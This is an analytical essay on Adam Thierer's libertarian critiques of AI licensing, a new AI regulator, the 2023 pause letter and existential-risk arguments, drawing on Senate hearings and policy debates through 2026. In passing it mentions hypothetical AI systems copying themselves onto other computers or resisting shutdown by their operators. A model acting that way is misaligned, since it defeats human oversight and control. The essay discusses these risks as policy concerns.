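# The Technology Liberation Front's critiques of AI licensing, new AI agencies and existential-risk arguments

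## The Technology Liberation Front and the policy default it defends

The Technology Liberation Front (TLF) is a libertarian American blog about technology policy. Adam Thierer, a think-tank analyst, started it with like-minded writers in August 2004, and he now writes nearly all of its posts on artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 he has argued there and elsewhere against AI licensing, meaning any rule that requires developers to get government permission before training or releasing certain AI models. He also opposes a new federal agency for AI, pauses in development, and legal limits on computing power. Such limits usually rely on a compute threshold, the number of training operations above which a rule applies to a model. They are meant to cover frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

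These positions share a legal default called permissionless innovation, under which the law allows new technology unless someone shows a specific harm. The opposite default, the precautionary principle, restricts a technology until someone shows that it is safe. Thierer has defended permissionless innovation for well over a decade, and most of his writing on AI applies it.

### The blog and its motto

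Thierer recalled in the blog's fifth-anniversary post (2009) that he had wanted a "Volokh Conspiracy for Tech Issues", a reference to a well-known group blog by law professors. Analysts, mostly at think tanks, would use it to discuss their research and react to the news. He and Tim Lee, its most prolific early writer, debated whether such a narrow focus made sense. In the first post, *Welcome to the TLF* (2004), Thierer complained that politicians who had once promised to leave the internet alone were now interfering with it. He listed the subjects the blog would cover, which included spam, spectrum, media ownership, online gambling and internet taxes but not AI.

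The blog had passed 5,800 posts by its seventh birthday, according to *TLF Turns 7* (2011). More than 50 people had written for it by 2019, though Thierer noted in *TLF at 15* (2019) that many had moved to other outlets or to Twitter.

The Technology Liberation Front's motto is "keeping politicians' hands off the 'net and everything else related to technology". Read literally, that rules out all technology law. Thierer and his then colleague Berin Szoka gave a more careful version in a 2009 essay, which *15 Years of the Tech Liberation Front* (2019) ranks as the blog's fifth most-read post on technology policy. They wrote that the cyber-libertarian tries to minimize state coercion and looks for voluntary arrangements instead. That amounts to a strong presumption against new government powers, but it leaves room for courts, consumer-protection agencies and product recalls, all of which Thierer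 accepts in his AI papers.

The policy default also leaves room for asking politicians to act. In a January 2024 post, Thierer called for federal law to preempt, or override, state law because he feared a growing patchwork of state AI rules. In September 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, he urged Congress to write a national AI framework "promptly". He thinks a federal statute is sometimes the only way to keep fifty state legislatures from interfering.

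### Where the AI writing appears

Almost all of the group blog's posts on AI now come from Thierer. Its *Artificial Intelligence & Robotics* category gained nine posts between mid-June 2023 and the end of 2024. Eight of them also appear in Thierer's author feed, and the ninth is about airspace for drones. All eight promote or summarize something from elsewhere: a study for the R Street Institute (the Washington think tank where he works), a column in The Hill, a podcast or a panel talk.

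Thierer began a running list of his AI work in July 2022. For 2023, it contains twelve essays on Medium and one TLF post, "Is AI Really an Unregulated Wild West?", which is largely a summary of an R Street article. It contains no TLF posts for 2024 or 2025. Thierer last updated the list on 3 April 2025, with a note at the top referring readers to Medium. As of May 2026, the newest post in the blog's AI category was a 19 December 2024 notice of a Federalist Society event video.

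Thierer now makes the argument at R Street, in testimony and in the press instead of on the blog. In *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action*, a news item on R Street's site, he predicted a "crazy-quilt" of conflicting state chatbot laws in 2026. Neil Chilson, who wrote five of the listed pieces with him between 2022 and 2024, continues to make the argument on Substack. At the time of that December 2024 event, Chilson was head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology.

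The posts are blunter than the papers behind them and can mislead when read alone. In *What Policy Vision for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), for example, Thierer dismisses the Biden White House's "AI Bill of Rights" of October 2022 as fear-based policymaking that breaks with a better tradition. He makes the same charge in the study that the post summarizes, but there he also welcomes the document's non-binding status and calls many of its recommendations unobjectionable as best practices. His worry in the study is that Congress, agencies or states will turn them into mandates, which is a narrower and more defensible complaint.

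### Affiliations and money

Thierer has spent his career at free-market institutions. Before R Street, he was a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, and earlier he worked at the Progress & Freedom Foundation, the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation. Thierer (2024) told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that he had recently served as a commissioner on the AI commission of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. When the commission reported in March 2023, R Street's blog published a post by Thierer with a title describing the report as a "constructive path forward".

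Thierer's employer, the R Street Institute, shares his position on new regulators. R Street says on its *Artificial Intelligence* page that America does not need "a convoluted new regulatory bureaucracy" for AI. In comments to the federal government in March 2025, it described itself as a nonprofit, nonpartisan organization that promotes free markets and limited, effective government. That description names no donors, so readers cannot tell from it whether companies with a stake in AI rules help fund the work. An argument can be sound whoever funds it, but much of this one rests on Thierer's interpretation of regulatory history, so it matters that he is an advocate.

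### From Mercatus to the 2023 studies

Nobody seems sure who coined the phrase "permissionless innovation". Yuval Goldfus, in *Permissionless Innovation – The Confusion of Means and Ends*, a commentary for a Hebrew University research center, credits Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation* with the best statement of the idea. Mercatus published the book's second edition in 2016. The book centers on what Thierer calls the permission question, which is whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and deploy something new. He predicts that requiring approval will leave the public with fewer services, worse goods, higher prices, slower growth and a lower standard of living. He condensed the recommendations into a ten-point blueprint, which he promoted in a 2016 post on the blog, along with his talks and slides.

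Thierer applied the idea to AI in 2017, in "Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy", a Mercatus paper with Andrea O'Sullivan and Raymond Russell. A year later he published "Soft Law for Hard Problems" in a law journal with Ryan Hagemann and Jennifer Huddleston Skees. Soft law means standards, codes of conduct and guidance that shape behavior without being legally binding. It fills a gap in the doctrine, since somebody has to govern a technology between its release and the first proven harm. Thierer had already told a conference in May 2017 that these informal methods were the main way the United States governed technology.

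His hostility to a dedicated agency is even older. In September 2014 he wrote a Medium essay against the idea of a Federal Robotics Commission, so he had most of his answer ready when a Senate hearing took up AI licensing in May 2023. The early date is evidence against the idea that he invented the position to benefit today's AI companies. But he also settled the framework before anyone had experience of frontier models, and it is unclear how well it fits them.

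Three R Street studies from 2023 restate it at length. *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (No. 281, March) makes the case for the default. *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (No. 283, April) covers the alternatives to new legislation, including sector-specific regulation, in which the agency already responsible for cars, medical devices or lending also handles AI in that field. Thierer recommends this study to people who will read only one. *Existential Risks & Global Governance Issues around AI & Robotics* (No. 291, June) covers existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

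### The case for the default

Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, begins with the unseen harm of blocking or delaying useful products. The victims of a harmful product that an agency lets through can complain, but people who would have gained from a product it blocks or delays never find out. The familiar example of such gatekeeping is pre-market approval, in which an agency licenses a product for sale only after proof of safety, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for drugs. Thierer objects that policy built on worst-case hypotheticals ignores these lost benefits.

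Thierer's main illustration is radio spectrum. At a 1959 hearing of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), an economist proposed property rights and auctions for the airwaves, and people in the room laughed. The FCC kept assigning licenses from the top down until it turned to auctions in the 1990s. By Thierer's account, this held back investment in new wireless services for decades. He adds that if the FCC had also controlled computers in the 1950s and had decided that only vacuum-tube mainframes served the public interest, the personal computer would probably have come much later.

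Thierer concedes that it is impossible to know how much earlier wireless markets would have grown. The same problem arises outside spectrum policy. Both the losses from a refusal and the harm that a precautionary rule prevents can only be estimated, because each depends on what would have happened under a different decision.

Gatekeeping also encourages what economists call regulatory capture, the tendency of an agency to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. Thierer describes how FCC licensing policy in the 1950s kept the aspiring television network DuMont from growing. American viewers then waited about thirty years for a fourth national network, Fox. The blog has long covered regulatory capture, and Thierer's 2010 compilation of research on the subject is its second most-read technology-policy post.

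Thierer also argues that nobody can list a new technology's dangers in advance, so society has to find them by using it, making mistakes and correcting them. He concedes that the internet brought privacy and security problems which people are still trying to solve, but he denies that lawmakers could have solved them beforehand without stunting the internet. That may be right, but learning from an error requires somebody to act on the lesson. In an October 2023 post, Thierer himself observed that the rush of interest in AI was crowding out a baseline federal privacy bill. By then, more than a quarter of a century after the Clinton administration had set the hands-off policy for online commerce, Congress had still not corrected a problem that trial and error had exposed long before.

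Thierer also objects to where precaution places the burden of proof. He writes that it treats innovators as guilty until proven innocent, when the law ought to treat them as innocent until proven guilty. The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is thin, and a developer who must prove safety can always be asked for one more test. Thierer points to the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which some academics have proposed as a model for AI audits. Its impact statements once ran to a few pages. They now average more than 600 pages and take about four and a half years, and small groups of determined opponents can use the process to stall a project.

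The criminal-law comparison is weaker than the example. Courts presume innocence because punishing an innocent person is a grave wrong, and the public accepts that some guilty people will go free as a result. That reason doesn't apply to a software product. If regulators wrongly allow one, the loss may fall on people who neither made it nor chose to use it. Thierer answers that product-liability suits, recalls and consumer-protection agencies can deal with those losses once they occur.

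Thierer relies on the internet as evidence that the default works. He says computing was "born free" because Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no license to launch a product. In 1997 the Clinton administration made that freedom official policy, issuing a framework in which it told governments to avoid unnecessary rules and let the private sector lead. By 2021 the US digital economy accounted for $2.41 trillion of value added, 10.3 percent of gross domestic product, and 8 million jobs. Thierer contrasts this with Europe, where he blames heavy regulation for the shortage of leading technology companies. Europe's smaller capital markets and a customer base split among many languages could also explain the shortage, and a comparison of two continents cannot rule out these explanations.

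In the American half of the story, Thierer gives much of the credit to Section 230, a provision of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 that shields online services from liability for what their users post. He says it worked because it spared companies the constant threat of lawsuits. Yet lawsuits are among the remedies meant to make permissionless innovation safe. In December 2023 he and Shoshana Weissmann argued on R Street's blog that generative AI would suffer badly without the same shield. That shield would free developers from one of the main checks that remain when they don't need permission to release a product.

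### Exceptions, and errors that nobody can undo

Thierer allows exceptions to the default. He accepts restrictions on pervasive facial recognition by police, where the state itself uses the technology. More generally, in his writing on permissionless innovation, he reserves precaution for harm that is probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic.

When the default applies depends on how those tests combine. If meeting any one of them is enough, a modest chance of an irreversible catastrophe qualifies, and the default doesn't apply in the case that worries supporters of AI licensing. If a harm must also be probable and immediate, hardly any danger from a future system will qualify before it arrives. Thierer's treatment of AI fits the stricter reading better, since he calls the existential risk from very powerful AI hypothetical and contrasts it with what he regards as the real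 danger of authoritarian control over computing.

The standard reply to permissionless innovation disputes the assumption that society can learn from its mistakes. Trial and error works when the first error is survivable, when people can trace it to its cause, and when they can still change course. A car recall meets those conditions because most of the defective cars have not yet crashed. A pandemic engineered with an AI model's help might not meet them, and neither might a system that its operators could no longer shut down. Damages and recalls would do little good after that kind of failure. Society's success in muddling through with earlier technologies is weak evidence that it could handle one, since none of those technologies failed in that way.

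Thierer has two answers. First, he argues that precaution can also do irreversible damage, because a treatment that arrives ten years late does nothing for the people who died waiting, and because the controls that would stop one existential risk can create another. Second, he wants developers to build safety in from the start and supplement that with voluntary audits, so his alternative does include steps before release. The first answer is a good reason to weigh the harms on both sides, but an after-the-fact remedy still can't work if the failure is unrecoverable. The second depends on whether competing companies will restrain themselves when no law requires it. The remaining dispute is about how likely an unrecoverable failure is and who should have to show it. Thierer puts that burden on whoever wants the rule, but for this class of harm, conclusive proof may not exist until the failure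 has happened.

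## The May 2023 Senate hearing and the case against AI licensing and a new agency

The dispute over the burden of proof reached Congress on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee to require licenses for the most capable AI models. Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush transcript of the hearing, he suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold.

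Senator John Kennedy later asked each witness which rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. According to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman said he would form a new agency that could license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke those licenses. He also wanted models to pass tests before deployment, including one for whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would audit the results.

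Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on which models should need a license. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and offhand he named two abilities: helping to create novel biological agents and manipulating people's behavior or beliefs. He told another senator that the license was meant for much more powerful future systems and that the models of 2023 didn't need it.

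Altman wanted startups, open-source developers and independent researchers to face lighter rules. He said the regulatory pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), is softer than what he told Kennedy because it asks for "licensing or registration requirements", and registration may only mean telling the government that a model exists.

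The other two witnesses disagreed with each other about a new agency. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted an FDA-style safety review before any product reached 100 million people, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for specific high-risk uses and told Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary. Her position was close to that of Thierer, who favors sector-specific regulation.

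In *What OpenAI's Sam Altman Should Say at the Senate AI Hearing*, which R Street posted the day before the hearing, Thierer warned that AI developers could expect "regular public floggings" in Washington. The senators thanked the witnesses instead. Thierer published a Medium essay the same day called "Here Come the Code Cops", and in its subtitle he warned of an "FDA for Algorithms" and occupational licensing for AI. On the blog, the essay appears only in a reading list under an event video, *Does the US Need a New AI Regulator?* (2023). He made the full argument in a piece with Neil Chilson for R Street that June.

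After the hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, took up the licensing idea in a framework that would require AI developers to register with an independent oversight agency. Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, covers the subcommittee's later AI hearing on September 12, with witnesses from Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Blumenthal hoped for a law within months, according to the news brief *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year's end*, but Congress did not pass one. Hawley's support is a little surprising because in May he had told the witnesses that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and had asked why Congress shouldn't just let injured people sue.

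### The expertise argument

Chilson and Thierer (2023), in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, make two main arguments against a new agency. The one about expertise runs roughly as follows:

1. The reason to create an agency is specialization. It should supply expertise that a problem requires and that Congress and the existing agencies lack.
2. AI is a general-purpose form of computation with applications in every industry, and its risks in transportation or policing are quite different from its risks in music or gaming.
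3. The expertise needed to judge those applications already sits in dozens of agencies.
4. An AI agency would therefore become a miniature copy of the whole government. With jurisdiction over all uses of AI, it would be a "shadow legislator" that replaced Congress and parts of those other agencies.

This argument works well against an agency with authority over every use of AI, which Marcus came close to proposing when he asked for a cabinet-level organization. It works much less well against Altman's proposal, because he wanted to license a few models regardless of how buyers used them.

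The argument doesn't apply to a frontier regulator because its second premise doesn't hold there. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen doesn't depend on whether a bank or a hospital later buys it. Testing for such dangers requires access to the model before release, people who know how to test it and, in some cases, classified information. A highway-safety regulator has little reason to acquire any of that. Chilson and Thierer acknowledge that AI has a common core of technical knowledge and that collecting it in one place may have some advantage. They don't pursue this point, though it is most of the case for a frontier regulator.

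Supporters of licensing envisioned such a regulator. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposes a license to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially one to develop it. It compares this to permissions governments already require in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency?* includes this passage next to Chilson and Thierer's objection.

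Chilson and Thierer can still reply that an existing body could do the testing. A June 2026 executive order lends this some support, since it has the director of the National Security Agency decide which advanced models its voluntary vetting covers. The need for distinct expertise is therefore a reason to assign the testing to someone, but it doesn't show that Congress must create a new agency.

They could also reply that a narrow agency might expand, particularly if it used Altman's manipulation threshold. People try to influence beliefs through advertising, political campaigning and ordinary conversation, so a regulator that licensed models based on their persuasiveness would soon be making policy for much of public life. A threshold based on biological agents carries far less of that risk.

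Blumenthal raised a more practical worry at the hearing, that companies would "run circles around" any number of new agencies that lacked money and scientific expertise. This is a particular problem for the frontier regulator, which would have to hire from the same small pool of specialists as the companies it licensed.

### The capture argument

Chilson and Thierer also argue that the leading AI companies would capture the agency. They say the risk of capture is highest when regulators make rules for a single industry, because the agency and the industry share an interest in not being disrupted. Companies that help write the first rules can also raise their rivals' costs, since a large company can afford a compliance department more easily than a startup or an open-source project can.

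This argument is hard to combine with the one about expertise because each is strong against a different kind of agency. An agency with jurisdiction over all uses of AI would deal with hospitals, banks, carmakers and film studios, whose interests conflict, so no single industry could easily capture it. A regulator for frontier AI alone would deal with a handful of companies and would be much easier to capture, but the expertise argument does not apply to it.

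Some of the evidence for regulatory capture comes from the hearing. Altman told Senator Cory Booker that only a few companies would be able to build the leading models, and that this had benefits because the government would have fewer companies to watch. Marcus warned that rules might keep out small players while changing nothing else. Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, writes in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026) that Altman's request surprised economists less than most people, because established companies have often sought regulation to escape competition. Lyons doesn't doubt that Altman's safety concerns are genuine.

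Altman's later position complicates that story. Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Transcript* that by May 2025 he was urging senators to take a hands-off approach. According to a summary quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, he called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous" for the industry. If licensing strongly favored incumbents, OpenAI had good reason to keep asking for it. Perhaps Altman no longer expected to shape the rules, or perhaps the political mood had changed. Either way, one executive's 2023 testimony is weak evidence about who would gain from licensing.

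Exempting smaller developers from licensing, as Altman proposed, would answer much of the complaint about rivals' costs. New York's RAISE Act exempts smaller developers by revenue. *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), an article in The Paypers, reports that from January 2027 large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The act requires no license, but a licensing law could use the same threshold, and a startup below it would pay nothing.

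With a revenue threshold, though, a new company with rich investors and few customers could train a dangerous model and remain exempt. A capability threshold would cover that company, but it would put the burden back on a newcomer. Lawmakers can choose which problem they mind less, but I don't see how a single threshold could solve both.

An exemption also doesn't stop an agency from going easy on the large companies it licenses. The FDA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the existing agencies Chilson and Thierer would rather rely on, also regulate particular industries and have the same weakness. The risk of capture is a good reason to limit a regulator's discretion and publish its decisions, but it isn't by itself a reason to prefer existing agencies to a new one.

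### Mandatory audits

Chilson and Thierer thought in 2023 that Congress would find a new agency too contentious and would probably turn to transparency rules instead, such as mandatory audits and impact assessments. They object that an auditor can check whether the numbers in a ledger add up, but has no scientific way to rank the privacy, safety, accuracy and other values that every AI system trades off. They add that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many audits would be obsolete before anyone finished them. They also argue that each required sign-off would give opponents of AI another chance to block a product, and that politicians could use audits to meddle with speech.

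The point about values is convincing for fairness audits, because people disagree about what is fair. It is less convincing for the tests Altman described, such as whether a model can copy itself onto another server. That is a factual question, even if people disagree about how much risk to accept. The point about updates depends on what triggers an audit. Requiring one for every software change would be unworkable, but a rule limited to newly trained frontier models would apply far less often.

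Chilson and Thierer accept voluntary audits as a useful industry practice, but these audits require ranking the same values and keeping up with the same updates as mandatory ones. Their real objection is to giving the government the final say over the result.

### "Just like an FDA drug"

In 2026, an administration that had rejected AI licensing began considering it. On May 6, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that officials were studying an executive order on new AI models. Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as wanting models released only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The immediate cause was Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

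A draft executive order would have given officials 90 days to review new AI models before release, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*. President Trump pulled it hours before the signing, after David Sacks, his former AI czar, warned that it would slow innovation. The order Trump signed on June 2 allows vetting for up to a month and lets developers decline to take part, Newsday (2026) reported. Sacks said the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

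Chilson and Thierer (2026) answered Hassett in a Substack post, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. Their main example is propranolol, one of the beta blockers that doctors now use widely for blood pressure. They say the FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for hypertension and angina until 1978. They cite expert estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. During the ten-year gap, American doctors could generally prescribe propranolol for those two conditions because it was already approved for other uses, but the manufacturer could not market it for them.

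They then compare the 10 to 15 years that a typical drug takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model typically stays in use. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the drug figure runs from discovery to registration and so includes years of laboratory work and trials as well as the FDA's review. On their numbers, the 90 days in the abandoned draft order would have taken 20 to 30 percent of a model's life, and a one-month review would take about 7 to 10 percent. OpenAI spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, though no law required it to. A government review that ran alongside a company's own testing might add little delay.

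Thierer's experience with other regulation gives him some reason to distrust a short deadline. Environmental impact statements were also only a few pages long at first. If AI reviews grew in the same way, the comparison with drug regulation would seem much more apt in ten years than it does now.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve something harmful or delay something useful, and Thierer had already argued in 2023 that the victims of delay go unseen. He and Chilson add that this makes officials too cautious, since nobody blames them for the "invisible graveyard" of people who died waiting. They recall the 1988 protest outside the FDA's headquarters, where more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists demanded access to experimental treatments.

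Leaving compliance costs aside, a review is worth its delay when

*p* × *q* × *H* > *d* × *B*

*p* is the chance that the model would cause a serious harm, *q* is the chance that the review would prevent it, and *H* is the size of the harm. *d* is the length of the delay in months, and *B* is the benefit lost per month. Chilson and Thierer concentrate on *d* and *B*. They are right that *B* could be large for a general-purpose tool, because a delay holds up medicine, cybersecurity and every other use at once. But unlike a patient with no existing treatment, people can keep using the previous model during the delay, so they lose only the difference between the old model and the new one.

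Lyons challenges *q*. He argues that a drug's chemical properties are fixed, while a model's behavior emerges from billions of parameters and a nearly infinite range of inputs, so nobody can certify it as safe. This is a strong objection to Hassett's phrase "proven safe" but a weaker one to testing for particular dangers. In Lyons's own example, Anthropic found Mythos's hacking ability through in-house testing before release. He takes this as proof that companies will police themselves, but it also shows that a test can find a dangerous ability in time for somebody to act.

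The drug analogy is weakest on who gets hurt. A drug mostly harms the patient who takes it, usually on a doctor's advice. The protesters of 1988 were asking to risk their own lives, which gave their demand much of its moral force. People who die in an engineered pandemic, or because an attack shut down their hospital's computers, never agreed to the risk. Senators at the 2023 hearing compared AI to nuclear power plants, which are a closer match for this kind of harm. Delay can also hurt third parties, for example if a hospital gets a defensive tool too late. That harm belongs in *B*, and it is why Chilson and Thierer's suggestion of early access for cybersecurity defenders is a good one whether or not Congress requires a license.

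Some scholars of the FDA share part of their skepticism. Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024) examine approval regulation, in which the government grants a license based partly or wholly on the results of required experiments. They find that a simple version would fit frontier AI badly because regulators would struggle to define the product, the harms are too uncertain for anyone to put odds on them, and the risks may spread from one place to another. At the hearing, Marcus gave an example of the difficulty of defining the product. Within weeks of OpenAI's release of plug-ins for ChatGPT, outsiders had built Auto-GPT, software that let a model use the internet and source code, and a license for the original model would not have covered those abilities.

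Risks that can spread strengthen the case for some control before release, but they also make the FDA's methods less useful. Marcus suggested releasing a system to a million or ten million people before allowing 100 million, much as drug trials grow in stages. That could expose common failures such as bad medical advice, but it would offer little protection against a model that can help build a weapon, because a single malicious user among the first million could use it to do so.

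### The free-speech objection

Chilson and Thierer also argue in their 2026 piece that a drug-like approval process for tools that generate speech sounds like an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that blocks speech before anyone hears it. They had already suggested in their 2023 piece that if code is speech, algorithms are too.

American courts are hostile to prior restraints but have not ruled them all out. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's procedure for licensing films. It accepted that a state could require advance submission if the censor carried the burden of proof and a court could rule promptly. If releasing a model counts as speech in the same way, Hassett's version is vulnerable to a constitutional challenge because it would make the developer prove safety.

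The strength of the First Amendment objection would depend largely on what the license tested. A rule based on persuasion would single out a model for its effect on people's beliefs, which is close to the center of what the amendment protects. The government would have a much better case for a rule based on whether a model can break into computers, because that rule concerns what the software does. A rule about biological weapons would fall somewhere between, since the dangerous output may be written instructions. The objection seriously limits how Congress could write a license, but it does not obviously rule out every license.

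### The bills of late 2026

Congress again had a licensing bill before it by December 2026, when *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the publication Transformer, described Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Both proposals, neither of which is law, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

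The "shadow legislator" argument has limited force against the MONITOR Act because the bill is aimed at advanced models. Regulatory capture is a better objection to that bill and to the SAFE AI Act, whose evaluators would work every day beside the people they were assessing. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule addresses the victims whom the drug analogy leaves out, but the bill's slow start may be a bigger problem. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and if models last only 10 to 15 months, the ones on sale when the bill passed would be gone by then.

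## The pause letter, existential risk and limits on computing power

Two months before Altman asked for licensing, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter signed by more than a thousand researchers and executives. The signatories called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Labs and outside experts would spend the time writing shared safety protocols. If the labs would not pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

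The letter's signatories also wanted the protocols to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Thierer's comparison with criminal law fits, because developers would have had to meet the same standard of proof as criminal prosecutors.

### Yudkowsky's article and the blog's paraphrase

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has warned about advanced AI for two decades, declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He argued in TIME that superhuman AI, built with anything like current methods, would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He wrote that nobody knows how to make such a system care about people or can calculate in advance which training run will produce one. He thought solving the problem could easily take thirty years, and that trial and error would not help because the first serious error would kill everyone.

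He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every graphics processor sold, and keep lowering the legal limit on training computation as algorithms improved. He wanted the states in the agreement to be ready to destroy a cluster by airstrike if a country outside it built one. He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

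Thierer replied on April 7 in the Technology Liberation Front's *On Pausing AI* (2023). He wrote that Yudkowsky wanted governments to consider airstrikes on data centers "or even be open to the use of nuclear weapons", and called this "quite insane".

Yudkowsky's article proposed conventional airstrikes, not nuclear ones, and the nuclear risk was that the country under attack might retaliate. He had explained this on Twitter on March 31, a week before the blog post, and added that the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons still made sense to him. Thierer and two co-authors had also described the proposal more accurately in AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), published the day before the blog post, as airstrikes even if they might lead to a nuclear exchange. But in his June study Thierer again wrote of airstrikes "potentially even with nuclear weapons".

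The real proposal is alarming enough that Thierer could have attacked it without changing it. It would have governments risk nuclear war over a data center because of a forecast that most of them don't accept.

He also described the letter as a call to pause "deployment and research". The signatories asked only for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and wrote that they did not mean a pause in AI development in general. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) repeated the point and added that products already on the market could stay there.

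### Whether six months would have helped

Thierer's post relies partly on a Bloomberg Opinion editorial. The editors thought six months would do little to halt AI and that a brief pause might even be useful if it made people think about safety. But they worried that the pause would grow into a general opposition to progress.

The Future of Life Institute responded to the objection that foreign competitors would catch up during a pause by saying that six months was too short for that. This is plausible, but six months is also a short time to solve a research problem, as Yudkowsky complained. The institute conceded that its wider program would take longer and hoped the pause would build political will for it. In a later debate in the comments on the essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, one commenter thought a pause would be useful only if governments used it to set up rules that outlasted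 it, because the labs could otherwise make up much of the lost time afterwards.

The institute cited the precedent of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA research after halting some experiments. Asilomar shows that scientists can pause research and resume it safely. But the biologists paused voluntarily, so the conference is a better precedent for the self-governance Thierer favors than for a government moratorium. They also had much less money at stake than AI companies did in 2023, when no leading lab paused.

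### Technopanic and threat inflation

Thierer's post describes the reaction to AI as a "technopanic" that was growing faster than any other he had covered in 31 years. He made the argument at length that June in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023), which accuses critics of technology of using "existential" too loosely. He borrows the term "threat inflation" from foreign policy scholars, who use it for attempts to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. He warns that if people hear that every new technology could end the world, they will stop listening when one really could.

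His example of loose usage is a book that calls big technology companies an existential threat. His complaint about the book is fair, but Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom use "existential" literally, to mean human extinction or something close to it. They may badly overestimate the danger, but showing that would require the disinterested analysis mentioned in the definition, which Thierer doesn't supply for AI.

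He also concedes that some precautionary regulation may be needed to avoid the risks from killer robots, which he says everyone would agree are "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic". He is less open to precaution when he discusses superintelligence.

The study ends with Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life would end before the century was over unless the world united under a single government. No world government emerged, and humanity survived. In the Technology Liberation Front's summary of the study, Thierer calls Russell "very wrong" and is thankful that Russell didn't get the world government he wanted.

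Russell's essay was slightly more careful than this. He listed a third possibility, a return to barbarism after a catastrophe, and he made an exception for something unforeseeable. He was still too confident, and the example is a good warning against treating world government as the only alternative to extinction. But it is much weaker evidence about whether the danger was real. Humanity got through the Cuban missile crisis, but a single good outcome is compatible with quite a high risk of a bad one. Governments also acted to control nuclear technology. They guarded the materials closely, signed treaties and sent inspectors.

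### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Thierer argues mainly against Bostrom because Bostrom, unlike most advocates of global regulation, had set out specific controls. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilization that discovers it.

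He imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would use one, and police could not undo the damage afterwards. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless humanity first develops much stronger policing and global governance. The hypothesis concerns technology in general, so someone could accept it and still doubt that AI is a black ball.

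The study lists five controls from Bostrom:

1. Stop dangerous information from spreading.
2. Restrict access to materials, instruments and infrastructure.
3. Deter wrongdoers by making it likelier that they get caught.
4. Be more cautious and assess risks more carefully.
5. Set up surveillance and enforcement that can interrupt a destructive act in progress.

Thierer thinks that restricting materials, deterring wrongdoers and assessing risks might work for killer robots. He mostly objects to worldwide surveillance, arguing that nobody has explained who would pay for it or run it, and that rogue states would stay outside it. Because the same science has good and bad uses, the monitors would have to watch nearly all research, which would discourage work that reduces risks. A government able to watch every laboratory could also use that power to repress people.

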